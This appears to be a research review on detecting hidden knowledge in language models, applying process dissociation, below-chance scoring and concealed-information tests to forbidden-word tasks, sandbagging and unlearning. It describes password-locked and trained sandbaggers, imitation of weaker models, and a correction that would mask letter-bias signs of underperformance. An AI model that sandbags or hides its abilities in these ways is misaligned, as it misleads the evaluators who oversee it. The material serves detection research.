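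In one word-completion experiment, people recalled almost twice as many studied words under inclusion as under exclusion when the experimenters described the exclusion task as a test of creativity. When the experimenters stressed that recall mattered equally in both conditions, most of the difference disappeared, but people still took longer on inclusion trials, apparently because they were trying harder to remember.

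The method also assumes that control and automatic influence are independent. If half the words are memorable, with C and A both at 0.80, and half are weak, with C at 0 and A at 0.20, the averages are again 0.40 and 0.50. The overall inclusion rate is 0.58 and the exclusion rate is 0.18, which gives the right value for C but an A of only 0.30. The estimate of A is too low because people can best exclude the words with the strongest automatic influence.

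Debner and Jacoby defended independence by looking for a change that affected one estimate but not the other. In three experiments, dividing people's attention lowered C but left A about the same. When other researchers had people think more deeply about the words while studying them, estimates of A fell, even when exclusion rates were not close to zero.

### Learned sequences

Psychologists have also applied the procedure to knowledge that people acquire through practice. In a 2001 experiment, 24 students in Brussels pressed keys to follow a dot that moved between four positions. Unknown to them, the dot repeated a sequence of 12 moves. For half the students, the dot moved immediately after each key press. For the rest, it moved after a quarter-second pause, which the researchers expected to help them learn the sequence consciously. Both groups slowed down when the researchers briefly switched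 to a different sequence, so both had learned something about the original one.

The students then made 96 key presses trying to match the sequence as closely as possible, and another 96 trying to avoid its patterns. When trying to avoid them, the group without the pause produced an average of 37.7 three-move fragments from the practised sequence and 31.6 from a sequence they had not practised. The group with the pause averaged 30.4 and 31.8, respectively. The researchers concluded that the group without the pause had little control over what it had learned.

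Each group had only 12 students, and every student did the inclusion task first, which gave them extra practice at the patterns they then had to avoid. Barth (2019) reports in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Sequence Learning* that tests conducted with Stahl and Haider showed that the procedure's assumptions do not hold in this setting. Barth concludes that such studies, previously the most convincing evidence for two separate types of learning, do not provide firm evidence for them.

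The criticism applies most directly to the estimates of C and A. People trying to avoid the practised sequence still produced more of it than of a comparable sequence, and this observation does not depend on the equations.

### Telling a model not to say a word

No published study appears to put a language model through both conditions and estimate C and A from the results. Researchers have borrowed related methods. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) adapts tests of priming, procedural memory and conditioning. In its procedural items, a model practises something, continues through a distracting conversation and then takes a test. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) used prompts that asked models to include a word and others that asked them to leave it out, but it did this to build vectors for steering the output, not to estimate control.

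In the closest experiments, researchers tell a model not to use a particular word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use that word. Despite the instruction, the model used the word in 5% of its answers where the word's normal probability was below 20%, and in 44% where it was at least 80%.

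The second group shows partial control. The word appeared far less often than it would have without the instruction, but the model still gave it in almost half the answers. If forbidding the word had no effect on A, C would be between 0.45 and 0.56 under the exclusion equation, depending on the exact baseline.

Part of this failure may come from the questions. The letters "tab" can be completed as "table", "tabby" or "taboo", so a person told to avoid one of these words has a good alternative. A model that has to name the capital of France in one word without writing "Paris" must give a wrong or evasive answer. It may break the rule because its training favours correct answers, even if it is able to leave the word out.

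The party game Taboo allows more freedom, since players describe a target word without using several related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play it with 194 Italian cards. They also asked for descriptions without listing any forbidden words in the prompt, to measure how often the models would use those words anyway. The table gives the share of descriptions that contained no forbidden word or close relative of one.

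| Model | No rule given | Rule given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | not given separately | 97.4% |

Both models therefore had considerable control over words they would normally have used. Reasoning seems to help, perhaps because a model can check a draft before answering. People showed a similar difference, following the same strict rule in 82% of the descriptions they improvised aloud and 98% of those they wrote with time to think.

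But the reasoning run also differed in its penalty on repeated tokens, which the researchers used to prevent loops. Such penalties commonly cover the prompt as well as the reply. If this one did, it directly lowered the scores of the forbidden words, which the prompt had listed. That might explain why the reasoning run contained no exact uses of a forbidden word, only related forms.

### Words that stay out of the text but still affect it

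A model can avoid a word and still write differently because of it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for such effects, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 17 concepts and 136 requests, such as describing an arctic environment. One version of each request told the model to include a concept, such as a white bear, another told it not to mention the concept, and a third did neither.

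The model mentioned the concept in 48.3% of texts when told to include it, 0% when told not to and 10.0% when told nothing. No one has come closer to the two conditions of process dissociation, but its equations give C = 0.48 and A = 0 for these results. A is supposed to include the baseline, so it should be at least 0.10. The researchers also excluded texts that broke the instruction not to mention the concept from their analyses of suppression, so the model's true failure rate may not be 0%.

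When models were told not to mention a concept, their texts were slightly closer in meaning to it than texts written with no instruction about it (a difference in similarity of 0.012, 95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

This is weak evidence of an influence the model could not control. The instruction banned a concept by name but did not ban everything connected with it. A ban on mentioning self-harm also suggests what the text might be about, and a human writer could reasonably respond by discussing safety. To show a failure of control, researchers would have to forbid the related ideas too and find that those ideas still appeared more often than in a suitable baseline.

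Probes could also detect the concept in the model's hidden states while it was obeying the ban. This is partly unsurprising, because the prompt named the concept and some probes read the prompt's tokens. But probes still detected the concept when Ramnauth and Scassellati used bans that described it without naming it. They did not intervene on these states, so they could not tell whether the information helped the model obey, pushed it towards the concept, or did neither.

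### When the instruction supplies the word

In Debner and Jacoby's experiments, people could learn which word to avoid only from the flash, so successful exclusion showed that they had registered the word and could act on it. Telling a model not to write "Paris" gives it the word to avoid. Success then shows that the model can follow an instruction about a word, but not that it can control something it already knew.

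Naming the word in the instruction can also make the model more likely to produce it. Suppose a model normally answers with a certain word 10% of the time, and reading the word raises its automatic influence to 25%. With a C of 0.40, the exclusion rate is 0.25 × 0.60, or 15%. A researcher who compared this with the 10% baseline would find an uncontrolled influence and might attribute it to something the model had learned, even though the instruction created it.

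Rana found direct evidence of this effect. The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model's most probable answer broke the rule, and in 13% of the cases where that answer followed it. The effect was clearest when the word had been improbable before the instruction. On 62 of 1,004 such questions, the model gave the forbidden word, and the instruction had raised its probability by an average of 41 percentage points.

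That figure exaggerates the general effect, because Rana chose these 62 questions by their outcome, and a word usually needs a high probability to become the model's first choice. On the other 942 questions, the instruction lowered the word's probability by about 2 points. The two figures imply an average rise of less than one point across all 1,004 questions. Where the word had been very probable, the instruction lowered its probability by about 56 points on average. Naming a word therefore makes it more likely on some questions, but this was not the usual reason this model failed.

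An intervention supports the distinction. Rana copied hidden states from runs without the ban into late layers of runs with the ban. Where the model had obeyed, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points, so those layers had been suppressing the word. Where the model had failed, it lowered the probability by up to 15 points, which suggests that the ban had made the word more likely. The model's attention to the word did not predict whether it would obey, since it attended more to the word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

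*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 5,000 prompts that named a topic, banned a word and then added filler text of varying length. The paper reports that banning a word usually made it more probable at first. The effect was strongest when the filler concerned the same topic and weakest when it repeated earlier material. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed little or no such effect.

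Their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the ban. One compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest fillers, but any recently mentioned word might become less probable as more text follows it. The other uses a prompt without the ban, but that prompt doesn't mention the word either. A better control would mention the word just as recently without saying whether to use it.

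### A version that could work for models

A valid test would start with knowledge that researchers had put into the model. For example, they could train it on documents about an invented festival and keep a copy that had not seen those documents. They would then ask both models to name a city in connection with the festival, a question with many possible answers. The rate at which the copy named the right city would be the baseline, just as words that did not fit the letters provided one for Debner and Jacoby.

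One instruction would be to name the city where the festival takes place, and the other would be to name any city except that one. Neither instruction includes the city's name, so a model can exclude the city only by using what it learned. An instruction to give the least likely answer would also leave the target unnamed. Describing the target by its meaning, as in a ban on alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", would be less suitable because the description identifies the concept about as well as its name does.

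The prompts for the two conditions should be as similar as possible in length and wording, and the instruction should come after the question. The model would then process the question identically in both conditions, because later tokens cannot affect how it processes earlier ones. Researchers can't arrange this with people, who usually know before a trial which instruction applies.

Even if the model processed the question identically in both conditions, it might not retrieve the city equally well afterwards, so researchers would also need to check the hidden states where it begins its answer. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, probes on the last token showed that information about the concept persisted into late layers when the model was told to include it, but faded when told to leave it out. The fading might mean that the model had retrieved less, which would violate the assumption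 that C and A stay the same, or it might be how the model excluded the concept. To tell which, researchers would have to find the states that carry the learned answer, show that removing them returns both conditions to the baseline, and check that those states are equally active before the instruction begins to affect them.

Testing models instead of people avoids one problem with the independence assumption. An experimenter can usually test a person on a word only once, and so has to average over words that differ in strength. With a model, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer from the logits and calculate I and E separately for every question, which removes the errors caused by mixing strong and weak items.

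The equations may be wrong for models even so. They treat control as all or nothing, so that it either works on a given trial or fails completely. An instruction might instead push the logit of an answer up or down by some amount. Suppose an inclusion instruction adds 2 to the log-odds of the target and an exclusion instruction subtracts 2, and consider one answer that the model rarely gives and one that it usually gives:

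| | No instruction | Inclusion | Exclusion | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare answer | 12% | 50% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Common answer | 88% | 98% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.97 |

The automatic tendency has not changed in either case, yet A comes out below the baseline for the rare answer and above it for the common one. A researcher could mistake the second result for uncontrolled knowledge. Like the estimate for the rare answer, the estimate of 0 from Ramnauth and Scassellati's figures is too low, because the baseline there was 10%. Before calculating C and A, a researcher should therefore measure how the instructions change the logits across many questions and see which model of control fits. Comparing E with the untrained copy's baseline does not require either model of control.

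### What failed exclusion means for withholding

Suppose the trained model named the festival's city more often than the untrained copy did, despite an instruction to avoid it. If it followed the same instruction for other facts, it probably did not misunderstand the instruction. The result would show that the knowledge affects the model's answers and that the model cannot prevent this under those conditions. This would count against withholding, which requires the ability to keep the knowledge out of its answers.

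Success would be less informative. If the model named the city less often than the untrained copy, it would have used its knowledge to avoid the answer. This would show that it can withhold the answer when asked, but not that it does so unasked. If it named the city as often as the untrained copy, it might have excluded the city on some trials and failed to on others, or it might never have retrieved the fact. The inclusion condition would help to distinguish these cases.

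A model that fails to exclude something when instructed may still have been trained to withhold it. Cywiński and colleagues trained their model to deny knowing the user's gender, and such training may produce control that a one-line instruction does not. Test conditions also matter. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b broke the rules of Taboo on 28% of the cards, but with reasoning and the repetition penalty it did so on fewer than 3%. A researcher who suspects a model of withholding an answer should therefore test exclusion with the same prompt format, and the same amount of reasoning allowed, as in the case that raised the suspicion.

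## Does scoring below chance show that a model is hiding the answer?

A person who knows the answers to a two-option test but avoids them will score well below the 50% expected from guessing, so a very low score can reveal knowledge. Clinicians call this symptom validity testing and use it to check claims of lost memory, hearing or sight. Researchers face a similar problem with language models, because a model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous skills may lack those skills or may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

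### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose each of n questions has m equally plausible options and the person guesses every time. The probability of exactly k right answers is

P(k) = n! / [k!(n − k)!] × (1/m)<sup>k</sup> × (1 − 1/m)<sup>n−k</sup>.

The chance that a guesser would do at least this badly is the sum of the probabilities of the observed score and all lower ones. For 35 right out of 100 two-option questions, it is 0.0018. A person could score this low while knowing only 30 of the answers. If they deliberately chose the wrong option on those questions and guessed on the other 70, they would score 35 on average.

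Extra options make the test weaker, because a guesser then gets fewer questions right. With ten options, a guesser has a 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, chance of getting all 20 questions wrong. The table gives the highest score for which guessers do that badly or worse at most 5% of the time. The last column shows how often the 100-question test would detect the person who knows 30 answers and avoids them.

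| Options | Limit for 20 questions | Limit for 100 questions | Avoider caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 right | 41 right | 94% |
| 4 | 1 right | 17 right | 51% |
| 10 | none low enough | 4 right | 16% |

Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum calculated similar limits for hearing tests in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (2020). They found that with 20 trials and eight or more options, even a score of zero is compatible with guessing. Some of their limits count too many scores as significant, because they use the probability of the exact score instead of that score or any lower one. For example, they would count 6 right out of 20 two-option questions as significantly below chance, although guessers score 6 or fewer 5.8% of the time.

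### What the test catches in people

That score came up in a criminal case that Jelicic (2018) describes in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*. A man accused of stabbing his girlfriend to death said he had no memory of the crime. Forensic scientists reconstructed it, and examiners wrote 25 two-option questions about details that neither he nor his lawyer had been told. Ten forensic psychologists then chose the more plausible answer to each question. The examiners dropped five questions because one option looked more plausible than the other, which could have swayed the guesses of someone who knew nothing about the crime. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

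Someone guessing would have a 6% chance of scoring so low. Jelicic concludes from this that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine, but that chance also depends on how many such claims are genuine and how often people feigning amnesia score this low. If half of such claims were genuine, and half of the people feigning amnesia scored this low, about 10% of those with such a score would have genuine amnesia. If nine in ten claims were genuine instead, about half would. The examiners also had other evidence, including the man's score on a questionnaire designed to detect feigned symptoms.

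A score far below chance is much stronger evidence, but many feigners never score that low. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory studies catch 40% to 60% of feigners while clearing about 95% of genuine performers. About 40% of participants in such studies say they chose wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% say they mixed right and wrong answers so that their score would look like guessing.

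Orthey and colleagues studied 73 people who used the second strategy to fake red–green colour blindness. In the standard version of the test, the number of right answers did not separate them from simulated guessers (AUC 0.53). The order of their answers separated them moderately well (AUC 0.69), because people trying to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often.

Cacioli notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) that below-chance scores are rare outside the laboratory, even among people who feign. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) examined results from 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment and found that giving several tests was more likely to produce a below-chance score than giving one. The method is highly specific, meaning that it seldom flags someone who is really guessing, but it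 misses many people who are not.

### Three small models told to underperform

Cacioli ran a preregistered pilot to test whether the method works on language models. He gave Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics). Each model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. Under one, the models were told to "deliberately underperform" and answer like a much weaker model. Cacioli predicted that this instruction would push accuracy significantly below chance (10%) in at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

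It did so in none of them, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%. But on about a third of the questions in another condition, the models had to choose the answer they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy in economics then fell to 2.4%. These are the averages over the four subjects:

| Model | Honest | Underperform | Least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 6% |
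| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 5% |

Cacioli describes three ways the instruction to underperform failed to produce below-chance scores. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as in the honest condition on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed many answers but concentrated on the middle letters, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26%. When Phi did change its answers, it shifted further towards J, a letter it already favoured.

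Favouring certain letters can lower a good score but cannot by itself push the expected score below chance. A model that always answers E gets 10% if E is right on a tenth of the questions. Favouring E can even raise accuracy on questions where E is correct. On physics questions of this kind, Llama's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher when it was trying to underperform than when it was answering honestly.

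The low scores in the last column show that Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers, although the evidence is more uneven than Cacioli suggests. He writes that these results would survive correction for multiple tests, but with about 167 questions per subject, only four of their eight scores would pass his strict threshold, and Qwen's 12% in law was above chance. Pooling the subjects gives a clearer result, since Qwen got about 38 of 668 questions right and guessing would give 67.

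Avoiding the right answer also takes less knowledge than picking it. Qwen scored 34% in physics when answering honestly, as would a model that knew 26% of the answers and guessed the rest. If it had avoided only the answers it knew and guessed on the other questions, it would have scored about 7%. Its actual score of 3% suggests that it also avoided right answers that it could not have identified. A model can do this if it rates the right answer as more plausible than at least one of the other nine.

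The same calculation shows a weakness in the main test, which required accuracy of about 6% or less. A model could have avoided every physics answer it knew and still scored above that cutoff. This weakness does not affect the pilot's negative result, because all 12 scores were well above 10%.

### Rotating the options

Llama might have favoured E and F because the question writers tended to put tempting wrong answers there. Cacioli checked this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) by repeating the experiment with each question's ten options rotated by one to nine places, so that every letter had a new option.

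Llama favored the same letters after the options were rotated. It chose E on 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, and F and G were its next most common choices both times. Its accuracy on the rotated questions was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Rotating the options had almost no effect on any model's accuracy in the honest condition, so the instruction to underperform caused this dependence on position.

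Cacioli had preregistered a stricter test of individual questions. If Llama was choosing by letter, it should give the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of them. It did so on 37.3%, followed the content to its new letter on 19.7% and did neither on 43.0%. By his criteria, the result was ambiguous. When he sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, the same-letter rate fell to 18.1%, but E and F remained the most common letters.

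The 37.3% match rate is weak evidence that Llama applied a rule question by question, because two sets of answers that shared only Llama's overall preferences would match about 31% of the time. The content of the options clearly still mattered. Llama chose E on half of all rotated questions but on 72% of those where E was right, so it favoured correct answers rather than avoiding them.

A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), told Llama-3-8B to work out the most likely answer and then avoid it, which is the behaviour that symptom validity testing is designed to detect. The model chose option I on 99.9% of questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly chance. It also chose I every time when the prompt gave the answer format but no question, so it probably failed to follow the two-step instruction and fell back on a default.

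A sudden preference for a few letters is therefore a useful warning that something has disturbed a model's answers, but either confusion or an attempt to underperform can cause it. Cacioli says the rate of false alarms under other unusual prompts is unknown. Phi's preference for J did not reappear in the second study, and only Llama models with 8 billion parameters have shown the strong pattern.

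### Larger models that do avoid the answer

Cacioli suspected that more capable models would avoid right answers instead of favouring certain answer letters. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do avoid right answers. They asked the models to answer 250 four-option reasoning questions at a set percentage of their ability.

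| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

A score of 1.2% means three right answers, while guessing would produce about 62 on average. Neither model could control its score precisely. When asked to perform at 30% of their ability, the models should have scored about 29%, slightly above chance, but both avoided nearly every right answer.

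Gan and colleagues give a general form of the argument that does not assume random guessing. Let p<sub>c</sub> be the share of questions whose right answer is letter c, and q<sub>c</sub> the share of a model's answers that are c. If its choices are unrelated to which answer is right, its expected accuracy is

Σ p<sub>c</sub> q<sub>c</sub>,

which must lie between the smallest and largest p<sub>c</sub>. On their questions, the smallest was 23.7%, for D. No preference for particular letters, however strong, can bring the expected score below that.

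They describe any score below the limit as proof that a model is using the answer to avoid it. But the limit applies to the expected score, so a model can also fall below it by luck. Claude's 22.4% is only about three questions below the limit and could easily be chance, while Gemini's 12.8% is too low for luck to be a likely explanation.

### Other reasons for a score below chance

Even a score of zero shows only that something related to the right answer is guiding the choice. Steffens and colleagues point out that a below-chance score on a hearing test may come from faulty equipment or a listener who has misunderstood the task. A model can score far below chance without hiding the answer if it matches its verdicts to the wrong labels, as the 4B logic model did when it had to answer A or B. The wrong options may also match a common misconception that the model has learned, so that it picks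 them as correct. Jelicic's examiners guarded against this problem by checking that both options were equally plausible.

The honest condition rules out these explanations for Claude and Gemini. In that condition, both got about 97% of the same questions right in the same format, so they had the knowledge and could match answers to letters. The other condition differed only in asking them to do badly. Their avoidance of correct answers was withholding in the sense used here, though it deceived no one because the researchers had asked for it. It also resembles success in an exclusion task.

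An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging on its own initiative may have no honest score for comparison. Changing the answer labels would help detect a reversed mapping, because a model that is avoiding an answer should keep avoiding it under any label. Giving the same questions to weaker models would show whether the wrong options mislead models that simply don't know the answer. Two-option questions would make the test most sensitive. If these checks did not explain a below-chance score, the score would be strong evidence that the model uses its knowledge of the correct answer to avoid choosing it, but the evaluator would still have to find out why.

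### Sandbagging with a plausible score

A model can also underperform without scoring below chance, as people do when they mix right and wrong answers. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, a little above chance. Its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters, so neither a below-chance test nor a check for overused letters would have detected the underperformance.

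Training can lower scores in a way that is easier to spot, at least at first. Gan and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen model to imitate a 1.7B one, then scaled the change in its weights up or down to reach a chosen accuracy. At the most extreme setting, 97% of the 4B model's new errors were answers of D, while the 1.7B model gave no letter more than about 28% of the time. Two Llama models put through the same procedure favoured A.

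Much of the lost accuracy came from a shift in criterion, like the small logic model's lean towards YES. At a less extreme setting, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from each letter's logit, and accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2% while D's share of the answers fell from 70% to 13%. The model had therefore kept more of its ability than its uncorrected score reflected. A developer could use the same correction to remove the most obvious sign of underperformance, the overuse of D, and still keep the score well below the original 89%.

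Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether sandbagging can be detected when someone tries to hide it. One team trained versions of a 70B Llama model to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, which showed that they still had the ability. Another team had to distinguish these from harmless models. When it was not allowed to train the models, it classified only one of five correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless models. Sandbaggers were hardest to detect when they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes.

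If a model sandbags on only some questions, looking at which ones it gets wrong can help detect this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a person-fit statistic, which measures how unusual a model's pattern of successes and failures is for its overall ability. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones, for example, would be unusual. The statistic flagged models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed across the whole test, because their answers looked like those of a less able model.

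## Can a recognition test tell a hidden answer from a missing one?

Police question suspects who may know more than they admit, a problem similar to the one evaluators face when they suspect a model of sandbagging. In the Concealed Information Test, the examiner presents the true detail among plausible decoys and measures the suspect's bodily response to each one, so the test does not depend on what the suspect says.

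### Lykken's mock crimes

Lykken tried this in a 1959 experiment (reprinted in American Polygraph Association, 1978). He randomly assigned 49 male students to act out a murder, a theft, both or neither. The "murderers" played poker with an assistant, pretended to kill the assistant and hid the weapon in a desk. An interrogator who did not know what each student had done then read out six multiple-choice questions about each crime, such as which drawer held the weapon. The students stayed silent while electrodes recorded their skin's electrical response to each possible answer.

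A student scored 2 points on a question if the true detail produced the largest response and 1 point if it produced the second largest. Lykken classified a student as guilty if the total was above 6 out of 12. This rule was right in 44 of the 50 interrogations of guilty students and all 48 interrogations of innocent ones.

An innocent person cannot tell the true detail from the decoys, so they should react most strongly to it only by chance. On a test with ten questions and five possible answers each, 3.3% of innocent people would react most strongly to the true detail on five or more questions, and 0.6% on six or more. An examiner can make false accusations rarer by adding questions. Lykken estimated that his shorter test would misclassify about one innocent person in 50, but this seems too low. If all orders of the five responses are equally likely, about 8% of innocent people would score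 above 6 and be misclassified.

The calculation fails if the true detail stands out for another reason. An innocent suspect may have read about it in a newspaper or heard it from the police. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's a match!?* that the test can show that someone recognises a detail but not where the memory came from. It therefore shows neither guilt nor an intention to deceive. A weak response is also ambiguous, because many of Lykken's mock murderers said afterwards that they had not noticed some of the objects he asked about.

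Recognition tests are highly accurate in the laboratory. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a meta-analysis with an average hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, and *Testing a potential alternative to traditional identification procedures* cites a later one with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the measure. *Decoding deception with the P300*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, covers tests that use the P300, a brain wave that is larger after stimuli a person finds significant. The average difference between knowledgeable and innocent people was 1.95 standard deviations when the true detail was personal, such as the participant's own name, but only 1.11 for details of a mock crime. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUCs of 0.92 and 0.78.

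Recognition tests are harder to use in real investigations. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes two studies of Israeli police cases. In one, the test wrongly flagged only 2% of innocent suspects but missed 42% of guilty ones. In the other, it wrongly flagged 5% and missed 20%. The police had asked each suspect an average of about two questions, while specialists recommend at least five.

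### Finding the option a model recognises

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto applies this design to hidden states. The method begins with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to conceal the answer. The researcher records the hidden state at the last token of each option, subtracts the average state of the wrong options from the state of the right one, and averages these differences over all the questions. The result is the recognition direction:

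w = mean over known questions of (x<sub>right</sub> − mean x<sub>wrong</sub>).

On a new question, each option j gets a score equal to the projection of its hidden state onto this direction,

r<sub>j</sub> = x<sub>j</sub> · w,

and the option with the highest score is the recognised answer. A divergence score then compares it with the answer the model gave:

D = max r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>given</sub>.

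Suppose hidden states had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the researcher used two known questions. If the right option differs from the average wrong one by (3, 0) on the first question and (1, 2) on the second, then w is the average of these differences, (2, 1). The researcher then asks which planet is closest to the Sun.

| Option | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |
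| Mercury | (2, 1) | 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 |
| Earth | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
| Mars | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |

The recognised answer is Mercury. If the model answers "Venus", D is 5 − 3 = 2, and if it answers "Mercury", D is 0. On a question the model knows nothing about, the four scores might be 2.4, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0, so D could not exceed 0.4 whatever it answered. We can calculate D without knowing the right answer.

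The researcher does need questions with known answers to define w, but only a few. In Gemma-2-9B, ten were enough to identify the concealed answer 82% of the time. The signal was strongest in the middle of the network, reaching 85% at layer 24, and had almost disappeared by the last layers.

### How well it works

Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer contrary to what they knew. Depending on the model, the method picked out the right option on 70% to 87% of the questions the model knew and 28% to 40% of those it did not, compared with 25% by chance. Other researchers had trained two versions of Gemma-2-9B to conceal knowledge. The method identified the right answer 93% of the time in the version that required a password to perform well, and 90% of the time in the version trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing when it starts to produce forbidden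 material.

Those figures describe how often the recognised answer is right. An auditor has the harder task of deciding whether a particular wrong answer hides knowledge. For this test, Dingeto counted a question as known only if the original model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options. The table gives the AUC for separating wrong answers to known questions from answers to unknown ones.

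| Model | D from hidden states | Text of the options only | Output probabilities | Hidden states and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer correctly only after a trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not given |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The column for the text of the options shows whether the right answer stands out without any knowledge of the subject, which would be the equivalent of a leaked detail. The right answer does stand out somewhat in the last two rows, but not enough to explain the hidden-state results. For these two models, the output probabilities did nearly as well as the hidden states because both models gave their false answers with low confidence.

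An AUC of 0.718 is too low for judging single answers. If D were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unknown questions would catch only about 20% of the concealed ones. For the password-locked model, it would catch about 54%. Asking more questions would help, as in Lykken's test. If errors on different questions were independent, the first model's average score over 20 questions would be about 3.6 standard deviations from that of a model that knew none of the answers. The errors probably are not fully independent, and a real model would know some of the answers and not others.

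### Reading the belief or reversing the output

A probe can identify the right answer from a lying model's hidden states without detecting any knowledge of it. If a model lies on every two-option question, a probe trained to find the right option only has to detect which answer the model is about to give and choose the other. Dingeto trained a probe of this sort, and it scored 98.5%.

The control uses four options, which makes reversal much less useful, since ruling out the model's false answer still leaves three candidates and a one in three chance of guessing right. The researcher also fits the direction on trials where the model answers honestly and tests it on trials where the model conceals. The belief and the output are the same on honest trials, so a probe cannot learn to recover the belief by reversing the output. If it learned to read the output instead, it would pick the model's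 false answer on concealed trials. The two-option probe fell to chance under this test, while the recognition direction still found the right option.

Adding the recognition direction can also change the model's answer. On questions Gemma-2-9B knew the answer to, Dingeto added the direction to the hidden states at one of the wrong options. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions. The direction that makes the model print the option's letter had no effect when added at the same tokens, so the recognition direction was not simply making the model print a letter. In Phi-4, adding the recognition direction changed the answer 12.2% of the time.

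This is limited evidence that the model uses the information. The intervention failed on four-fifths of the questions, and even if the model responds to an added signal, its ordinary answers may not depend on that signal. A separate experiment that removed the direction did not show that the model needs it.

### Known answers that go wrong by accident

The detector's comparison also leaves out questions the model knows but gets wrong for reasons other than concealment. It includes only questions the model knows and conceals, and questions it does not know. The errors of the 4B logic model that matched its verdicts to the wrong letters would belong to the omitted group. If that model's hidden states marked the right option, D would be high even though the model was concealing nothing. The same could happen when Llama chooses E and F under an unusual prompt.

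In Dingeto's experiments this hardly matters, because the instruction or the training is known to cause the wrong answers. An auditor who found a high D in an unfamiliar model would know only that the recognised answer and the given answer differed. To estimate how often unintended faults cause a high D, researchers could test models they had damaged without training them to conceal anything, for instance by fine-tuning them on an unrelated task or giving them a confusing answer format.

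### Concealment and unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. One method, RMU, trains the model so that text about the forbidden topic pushes its hidden states in a random direction. Another, NPO, treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected replies and trains the model away from them. In both cases, the developer wants to know whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it.

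For Dingeto, an answer counts as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and as erased if none of these works. The recognition results fit this distinction. After RMU, recognition in Gemma-2-9B fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers it had never learned. In versions of Qwen2.5-7B from other researchers, recognition of biology answers fell from 85% to 36% with RMU and 38% with NPO, compared with 35% for unknown questions.

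The effect was less selective than a developer would want. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition on that subject fell to 34%, but it also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

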